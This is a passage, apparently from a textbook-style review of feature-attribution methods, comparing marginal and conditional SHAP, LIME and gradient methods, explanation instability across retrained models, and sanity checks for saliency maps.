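The only difference is in the third row, because the mean of $x_1$ is 0 in the whole population (marginal) but 0.8 among cases with $x_2 = 1$ (conditional).

Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, if $x_2$ comes first, it adds 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for $x_1$. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 1 and $x_2$ adds 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. For a general correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions are $(1 - \rho/2,\ \rho/2)$, so an unused feature gets almost half the credit if it is nearly a copy of the used one.

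### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal rule is correct and that Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition was a mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number in the program's income field. An analyst can change that number without changing any other field, regardless of what causes what in the applicant's life. The marginal rule gives the average output when some fields are fixed in this way. In the example, changing the second field never changes the output, so its attribution should be zero.

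They back this up with numerical tests on linear models, where marginal SHAP came closer to the true contributions than conditional SHAP did. But they define the true contribution as the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, which is also the formula for marginal SHAP on a linear model. The tests show how far conditional SHAP departs from that definition, but they can't show that the definition is right.

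Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to the conditional rule. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

Conditional SHAP can even get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Take the model $100x + y$ and data in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The attribution for $y$ is about 16 for the input (1, 0) and about -8 for (1, 1), although a higher $y$ always raises the output. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$ in these data, so it indicates a high output.

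The objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as the teenage grandmothers in an example from *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) counts this as a major difference between the two rules. In the extreme case, two features are always equal. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then make identical predictions for every real person, but marginal SHAP gives all the credit to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the two features in both models.

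Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values fail as measures of feature importance except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique answer only for a given value function, and it does not determine which value function to use.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the two rules are useful for different purposes, and they test each use. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know what a particular model does. Conditional SHAP is "true to the data" and suits someone who wants to learn which measurements carry information about the outcome.

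In the first case, researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their means one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen because, in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value.

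In the second, more informative test, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP. However, marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

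Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, and conditional SHAP still assigned importance to that feature. Sundararajan and Najmi call this kind of result a failure, but Chen and colleagues also see a use for it, because it could reveal that a lender's model tracks a sensitive feature through its correlates. Both sides are right about what the number shows. It can reveal that the output varies with a feature, but not whether the model uses that feature.

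Recourse needs something else again. An applicant who improves one feature may cause another to change, and neither rule takes this into account. *Rational Shapley Values* considers a third value function, which averages over what would happen if somebody changed the known features in the real world. In the example with correlation 0.8, suppose the second feature causes the first. Raising it to 1 then raises the expected first feature to 0.8, and the attributions are (0.6, 0.4). If the first causes the second, they are (1, 0). The data and the model are the same in both cases, so only knowledge of the causes can decide. (Some papers, including Chen and colleagues', call the marginal rule "interventional", but they mean an intervention on the program's inputs.)

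Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the marginal rule. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and does not pursue the marginal one, although the most common software uses the marginal rule. Anyone comparing two sets of SHAP values needs to know which rule produced each.

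### Eight methods as local approximations

Gradients have no value function, so comparing them with SHAP takes a broader framework. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all do local function approximation. Each one fits a simple model $g$, in practice a linear one, to the complex model $f$ around the input $x_0$, and the weights of $g$ are the explanation:

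$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the set of simple models, and $\xi$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution $Z$ that defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits. Squared error compares the outputs of the two models, and gradient matching compares their slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood of $x_0$ | Loss |
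|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x_0 + \xi$, Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x_0 + \xi$, Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ | gradient matching |
| Gradient | the same, as $\sigma$ goes to 0 | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | $\xi x_0$, with $\xi$ uniform between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | $\xi x_0$, with $\xi$ uniform between $a$ and 1, as $a$ goes to 1 | gradient matching |
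| LIME | features on or off, exponential kernel | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | features on or off, Shapley kernel | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature off at a time | squared error on the fall in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise instead of switching features off. C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient need no baseline, and the other five methods use zero as the baseline here. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation do not fit the framework.

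The proofs for the gradient methods use the fact that a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the best match to a set of varying slopes is their average. With Gaussian noise, this average is SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, $\xi$ shrinks the whole input towards zero, so the neighbourhood is the line from the zero baseline to the input. Taking the slope with respect to the multiplier gives the factor $x_0$ in the method's formula. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use different losses, but with enough samples they converge to the same weights.

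For $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 2), the gradient depends only on the model's behavior immediately around that point, while Integrated Gradients depends on its behavior along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2). LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion use the outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), which are 0, 0, 0 and 2. The loan model that takes the smaller of two ratings has the same outputs at the corresponding corners for the applicant with ratings of 2 and 6. With the same settings, these three methods therefore give identical explanations for the two models, even though the models behave quite differently between the corners.

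### The no free lunch theorem

If every explanation is a fit to one neighbourhood, it may be wrong in another. Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

By the theorem, if an explanation $g^*$ has an error of at most some small $\epsilon$ throughout its own neighbourhood, then its largest error in some other neighbourhood of the same input is at least $d(f, G)$.

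The proof constructs that neighbourhood as the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{adv}$, the input where $g^*$ fits worst. The error of $g^*$ at $x_{adv}$ is at least $d(f, G)$, the smallest worst-case error of any simple model. For $x_1^2 x_2$, the gradient at (1, 2) corresponds to the linear model $4x_1 + x_2 - 4$, which is exact at (1, 2) and nearly right close by. At (0, 0) it predicts -4 while the true output is 0, so it would poorly explain the difference from that baseline.

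The theorem rules out an explanation that is best for all purposes, but it is less informative about any particular conflict. The bad neighbourhood may reach far from any realistic input, and the theorem guarantees a large error at only one point in it. It also does not guarantee that an explanation fits its own neighbourhood well. For example, the Shapley values (1, 1) predict an output of 1 at the corner (1, 0), where the true output is 0. For linear models, $d(f, G)$ is zero, so the theorem rules nothing out. A later section covers a stronger theorem about methods that are both complete and linear.

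### A rule for choosing, and its limits

Han and colleagues propose model recovery as a test for choosing a method. If the complex model already belongs to the simple class $G$, the method should return exactly that model for some setting of its noise. On continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, because they return a linear model's weights. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so they fail.

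The resulting advice is to use the first group, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication, for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary features. For features with several discrete values, none of the eight methods is guaranteed to recover the model, and the user would have to design a new one. Within each group, the user still has to choose a neighbourhood that suits the purpose.

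The advice for continuous features is debatable. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 10), the first group gives (3, 1) and the second gives (3, 10). The first shows which feature has more effect per unit, and the second shows which contributes more to the applicant's score compared with zero. Both are correct, so an explanation that fails the test need not be wrong. On-off methods can also miss what happens between the baseline and the input, which is a better reason to distrust them for continuous features. For example, if the output is a sine wave that is zero at both points, switching the feature off doesn't change the output, so the feature gets zero however steep the wave is.

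Han and colleagues ran three experiments, on data about life expectancy by country (20 features) and home-equity loans (24 features). In the first, their versions of seven methods closely matched the explanations from a standard software package. The explanations fell into two clusters, one from Gradient and SmoothGrad and the other from the remaining five methods. This helps explain why Krishna and colleagues found that Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad on tabular data but not with Integrated Gradients. In the second, they applied the methods to linear models, and the methods passed or failed the recovery test as predicted.

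The third experiment tested how well each method identified unimportant features, which should hardly affect the output when disturbed. When Han and colleagues set the chosen features to zero, the five methods in the larger cluster did best, but when they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did. A researcher can therefore determine which method wins by choosing how to disturb the input, so a benchmark result means little unless the disturbance resembles the change the user cares about.

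These experiments test the theory better than they show what happens in practice. Han and colleagues report that their neural networks classified 75% of the loan applications in the test data correctly, compared with 74% for logistic regression, so the networks may have been close to linear. Conflicts could be larger where the model is strongly non-linear.

### Telling a different question from an error

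Some conflicts happen by mistake, because the two explanations come from different versions of the model or explain different outputs, so the model and the output are the first things to compare. Retraining can change an explanation even when accuracy stays the same. In a loan model, the probabilities of default and repayment add up to 1, so each feature's SHAP value for one is the negative of its value for the other. Attributions for log odds and for probabilities are also in different units.

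The features must match too. If one method scores pixels and the other scores regions, summing the pixel scores within each region makes the comparison fairer, at least for a complete method. For conditional SHAP, both explanations must also cover the same list of features. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list, the importance of the other features fell.

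The next possible cause is random sampling. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ as much as LIME differs from SHAP, the user needs more samples before drawing any conclusion. Han and colleagues used 1,000 samples per explanation for their 20 to 24 features, after checking that the results had converged. They also note that LIME implementations don't test the small model on fresh samples, so it can overfit when there are few. Conditional SHAP needs special care because Chen and colleagues found that its estimates converge more slowly as features become more correlated.

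Completeness gives a quick check on Integrated Gradients. In the $x_1^2 x_2$ example, averaging the slopes at only ten points, from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 1$, gives attributions of 1.54 and 0.77. They add up to 2.31 instead of 2, which reveals the error. The same check is useless for KernelSHAP, because the program forces the values to add up to the right total even when the explanation is badly undersampled.

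Settings such as the noise width or LIME's kernel width are harder to classify. Each value defines a different neighbourhood, so a change in the explanation is legitimate if the user has a reason for choosing that value. Without a reason, a ranking that flips when the setting changes is an artefact of the default. Conditional SHAP has this problem on sparse data. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give all ten features identical attributions, because no two patients would then share an exact value and any single feature would identify the patient. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the attributions then depend on the similarity threshold, and nobody knows the right one.

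A control model can separate most of the remaining causes. The control is a sum of one-feature functions, fitted to the same data and explained with both methods using the same baseline inputs. Integrated Gradients, marginal SHAP and single-feature occlusion must then agree, apart from small numerical errors. If they don't, something is wrong with the set-up. If they agree on the control but differ on the real model, they differ because they divide up interactions differently, and more samples will not remove the difference. Conditional SHAP may differ from the others even on the control, which suggests that features are correlated. The gradient will usually differ as well, but for a linear control, multiplying each feature's gradient by its change from the baseline should remove the difference.

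## Why explanations change when the model is retrained

Explanations can also conflict when a single method explains two models that predict equally well. Suppose a lender records every applicant's income twice, once from her payslips and once from her tax return. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.99. One training run produces the model $f = x_1$, which uses only the payslips, and another produces $f = x_2$, which uses only the tax return. Both models output 1 for an applicant at (1, 1). As in the earlier example of two equal features, marginal SHAP correctly gives all the credit to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second, and so do Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a baseline of (0, 0).

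### The Rashomon set

Researchers call the models that predict about equally well on the same data a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define it as

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models under consideration, $\hat{L}$ is the average loss on the data and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the user chooses.

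Suppose the true outcome is the average of the two income features plus some noise. The best model is then $\frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$. Moving weight $\delta$ from one feature to the other raises the mean squared error by $2(1-\rho)\delta^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.99, putting all the weight on one feature raises the error by only 0.005. With uncorrelated features, it would raise the error by 0.5, the same increase as ignoring both features. Models with very different attributions can therefore belong to the same Rashomon set when features are strongly correlated.

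Laberge and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) found such differences among five neural networks trained on a simulated problem in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play exactly the same role. The networks' test errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. For an input whose four values were equal, four networks gave $x_2$ more importance than $x_1$. The other network, the second most accurate, did the reverse. The average SHAP values were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, although nothing in the problem justifies ranking either first.

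Laberge and colleagues handle this disagreement by keeping a statement such as "$x_1$ matters more than $x_3$" only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. This produces a partial order, in which some pairs stay unranked. In all five networks, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rank above $x_3$, and $x_3$ ranks above the irrelevant $x_4$, so only the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is left open. The hard part is searching the whole Rashomon set, which they can do for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks or boosted trees.

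### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. Their work is a preprint by independent researchers. It concerns importance over a whole dataset, where $\phi_j(f) \ge 0$ is, for example, the average size of feature $j$'s SHAP values in model $f$. The properties are:

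- Faithful: feature $j$ ranks above feature $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training can produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features. (Elsewhere, completeness means that attributions sum to the change in output.)

The theorem assumes that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, there is a model $f$ with $\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f)$ and a model $f'$ with the opposite order. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But $f'$ gives $k$ more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to $f'$.

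This nearly restates the assumption, since no single ranking can match two opposite ones. "Faithful" is also a weak requirement here, because a ranking only has to follow the attributions, whether or not they reflect what the model uses.

Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to address whether real training satisfies the assumption. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected error and the two attributions exchanged. A training procedure that favours neither feature should then produce each ordering of the two attributions half the time.

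Real features are rarely that symmetric, so Caraker and colleagues go too far when they write that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip". In their tests on breast-tumour data, two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin flip. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order only 2% of the time. On data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs changed order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Instability therefore requires similar importance as well as correlation.

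For retraining to change an explanation, something in the training must also vary. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, can train each tree on a random sample of the rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off and kept the data fixed, 50 runs with different random seeds gave identical rankings.

The theorem also does not account for the size of a difference. For the two income models, SHAP with the conditional rule gives (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). The order still reverses, but the difference is too small to matter. Caraker and colleagues say that the theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric causal roles. That may be true of the order, but they acknowledge that the software mode used in their experiments does not exactly implement the conditional rule.

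### How much the type of model matters

Boosting builds trees one after another and fits each to the errors that remain. The feature that the first tree splits on absorbs much of the signal it shares with correlated features, which leaves less for them to explain. Caraker and colleagues derive how many times more importance the favoured feature gets than the others in its group:

| Model | Predicted ratio | Reason |
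|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | the first feature absorbs the shared signal |
| Lasso | infinite | it keeps one feature per group and drops the rest |
| Random forest with $T$ trees | $1 + O(1/\sqrt{T})$ | the trees are independent, so differences average out |
| Neural network | no general formula | the result depends on the architecture and the random starting weights |

The boosting formula is only a rough approximation. At a correlation of 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but measured split-count ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The lasso result assumes that the lasso keeps exactly one feature per group, which is plausible for near copies but not for weakly correlated features. Caraker and colleagues did not test the lasso and random forest results experimentally.

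Explanations of neural networks were less stable than those of boosted trees on the breast-tumour data. With networks, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP explains little of the networks' instability, because only 11% of pairs were unstable across repeated explanations of one fixed network. The XGBoost figure is somewhat inflated because each run also used a different split of the data, and it fell to 23% when the data was fixed.

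### What the machine-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The impossibility theorem needs no axioms beyond its stated assumption about opposite orders. The boosting ratio needs more, including formulas for how often trees split on each feature and an axiom that importance is proportional to the number of splits. In their experiments, however, importance per split varied by about 35% for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth six. Their convergence result for averaging many models uses all the axioms, including one that makes importance per split the same in every model.

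Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. The check did expose two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. The preprint is still unclear in places. For example, it lists the formula for the variance of an average as proved in one passage and assumed in another.

### How common instability is

To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher in at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

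The 68% is a share of datasets, not of explanations. A single pair of features is enough to make a dataset count, even if neither feature matters much to the model. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because a pair with a true rate of 10% crosses the threshold in only 32% of such tests. But a pair with a true rate of 5% also crosses it 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with hundreds of pairs has many chances for this to happen.

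Their simulated lender used data with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages each feature's importance over $M$ separately trained models:

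$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_j(f_i)$$

If half of the lender's training runs produce $f = x_1$ and half produce $f = x_2$, averaging the explanations across runs gives the two income features equal importance. Averaging over $M$ models divides the variance of a single model's explanation by $M$. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, reports that DASH raised a stability score on the breast-tumour data from 0.339 to 0.925. DASH averages over models selected to use different features, but averaging over models retrained with new seeds was equally stable. Most users who want only a stable ranking can therefore skip the selection step.

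The closer two features are in average importance, the more models must be averaged to rank them reliably. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference across models. For the two tumour measurements, this is about 120 models. Averaging 25 models reduced their flip rate only from 45% to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of zero for averages of 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they could compute only one such average.

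Averages of symmetric features are almost never exactly equal, as the five networks showed. Caraker and colleagues therefore divide the difference between two averages by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. Tied features are left unranked relative to each other. A tie means that the difference was too small to detect with these models, though it might be detectable with more.

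The average also doesn't describe any single deployed model. If the lender uses $f = x_1$, an error in the applicant's tax return cannot have affected her score, yet DASH gives the tax return half the importance. Explaining why she was rejected requires explaining the model that rejected her. Caraker and colleagues recommend debugging a deployed model with its own SHAP values, accompanied by a warning about instability. DASH is more useful for learning which features models trained this way tend to rely on. It averages absolute values over a dataset, so it doesn't show whether a feature helped or hurt a particular applicant.

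A lender could avoid this mismatch by deploying the average of the models' predictions. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, averaging the models' signed attributions gives exactly the attributions of the averaged model. In Laberge and colleagues' example, the averaged model had a test error of 0.42, lower than that of any of the five individual networks.

### Switching to another class of model

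A lender may also replace a tree model with a linear one of similar accuracy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five predicted the same class. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. On census income data, the main features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, but education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two explanations.

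Neural networks fit this pattern less well. In a separate comparison, the average correlation was 0.83 between linear models and 0.72 between tree models, but only 0.55 between neural networks. Models from different classes had correlations of 0.51 to 0.53, so two neural networks agreed only slightly more than a network and a tree model did.

Thackshanaramana's main evidence that model class causes the disagreement is a test with identical training data. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which do not sample rows or columns, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. If so, the test does not measure ordinary variation within a class.

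The explanation software may also account for part of the gap, because the study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. The gap between tree-tree and tree-linear agreement was 0.26 for SHAP in the main study, but only 0.08 for LIME on five datasets.

Predicting the same class is also a weak form of agreement, because two models can both reject an applicant while putting her risk of default at 51% and 99%. If two models gave the same score for every possible input, their SHAP values would be identical whatever their type, given the same baseline data. The type of model matters because it limits the functions the model can learn. A logistic regression without product terms has no interactions in its log odds, so it can miss an interaction that a tree model learns, and their attributions then differ.

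Thackshanaramana suggests that a lender with several models average the rank correlations between all pairs of the models' explanations for one applicant. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. Both thresholds come from the datasets used to test them, so a lender would have to check them on its own data.

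## Checking that an explanation depends on the model

Explanations that change with every retraining are inconvenient, but a saliency map that looks the same whatever network it comes from can't explain any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this minimum requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In both, they destroyed what a model had learned and checked whether its explanations changed.

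### The randomisation tests

The first test destroys the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training:

1. Explain one prediction of the trained network and keep the map.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until no learned weights are left.
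4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first one.

In a variant of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to find which layers an explanation depends on. The gradient of a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes with the weights and passes the test.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and this one did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same explanations for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, those explanations can't reflect any real relation between image and label.

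Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used four measures of how similar two maps are. Two were Spearman rank correlations across pixels, one using the signed attributions and the other using their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. To see what unrelated maps would score, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

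### Which methods passed

| Method | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| SmoothGrad | map changes, but noisy edges remain | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs change, object stays visible | signs change, object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | map hardly changes | map changes, but still covers the object |

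Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the remark about SmoothGrad's edges but still counts the method as passing.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to judge. In the maps of a photographed bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception had been randomised, and the absolute values still correlated in rank with those from the original model. But the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who only looks at which pixels are bright might therefore miss a change that someone checking whether a pixel counted for or against "bird" would notice.

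The paper sets no numerical threshold for passing, and its measurements don't always support its verdicts. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did, yet Grad-CAM passed. One reason for its high similarity may be that Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so two of them can easily resemble each other.

### Why a failing map can look convincing

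An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no model or training data, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like a Guided Backpropagation map. The edges usually include the object's outline, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a picture will be reassured by seeing the bird's outline.

Even a random network can produce such outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analyze a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. It is constant within a uniform area, where the pattern of active units stays the same, and changes at an edge, where the pattern changes.

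Multiplying the gradient by the input also puts the input's shapes into the explanation. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so gradient times input is zero there whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure was still visible in the result.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input. They analyse a network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer. For each patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded positively to that patch, each multiplied by its weight in the final layer. Although the filters are random, those that respond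 positively to a patch resemble it on average.

In the ordinary gradient, about half of the final weights are negative, so the resemblances cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation throws away the negative weights, so the resemblances add up to the patch. With enough filters, the map for any class $k$ is therefore close to the image itself:

$$s_k(x) \approx x$$

For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand filters. Their argument extends to deeper random networks but doesn't apply directly to trained ones. In a trained network, they found that the Guided Backpropagation map of a tabby cat stayed almost the same whichever class they chose to explain, while the gradient map changed greatly.

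**Other modified rules.** Guided Backpropagation is one of several methods that send something other than the gradient back through the network. Another, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each layer below according to their contributions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight such methods, including several versions of LRP. Of the methods they class as modified backpropagation, the only one to pass was DeepLIFT, which sends back differences from a baseline instead of gradients.

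Several of the failing methods pass back only positive contributions, which is a problem, as a small example shows. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to that unit's neighbour. The explanation for "cat" starts at (1, 0) and the one for "dog" at (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
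| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

After three layers, the two explanations are nearly the same. Negative contributions can prevent this. If, at each layer, one lower unit received the sum of the two relevances and the other received their difference, the cat and dog explanations would become (1, 1) and (1, -1) after one layer and would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

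Sixt and colleagues prove the general result. Each layer of such a method multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^T$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

Since $\gamma^T v$ is a single number, the later layers can change only the scale or sign of the map $c$. The software usually rescales maps before drawing them, which removes any difference in scale.

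They checked this on 200 images with the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The failing methods' maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. For one picture, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. When the researchers changed DeepLIFT so that it no longer mixed positive and negative relevance, it failed too, as their theory predicts. For PatternAttribution, one of the failing methods, they have measurements but no proof.

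Whether an LRP explanation depends on the later layers varies with the version of LRP. The basic rule keeps negative contributions and, in many ReLU networks, gives the same result as gradient times input, so its explanations still depend on those layers. LIME, occlusion and SHAP avoid the problem because they work from the model's outputs, which always depend on the last layer.

Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were random. The original finding that these maps never change was therefore too strong. But with correct code, the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change when the last layer, which determines the class the network predicts, was random.

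### Objections to the tests

A method that depends on the model can still produce an unchanged map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and an untrained network may also respond to the digit because nothing else is there. The two maps then look alike even if the method is working correctly.

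They therefore designed tasks in which different models should rely on different parts of a picture. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to recognise what had been added, both with 99% accuracy. In a harder task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

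Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation. Their experiments, which rely on example pictures instead of similarity scores, refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the narrower finding about later layers. In the task with two photographs, the baboon never affects the label, so the early layers can learn to suppress it, and Guided Backpropagation can show this. But a user who asks why one network chose "cat" over "dog" needs the information in the last layer.

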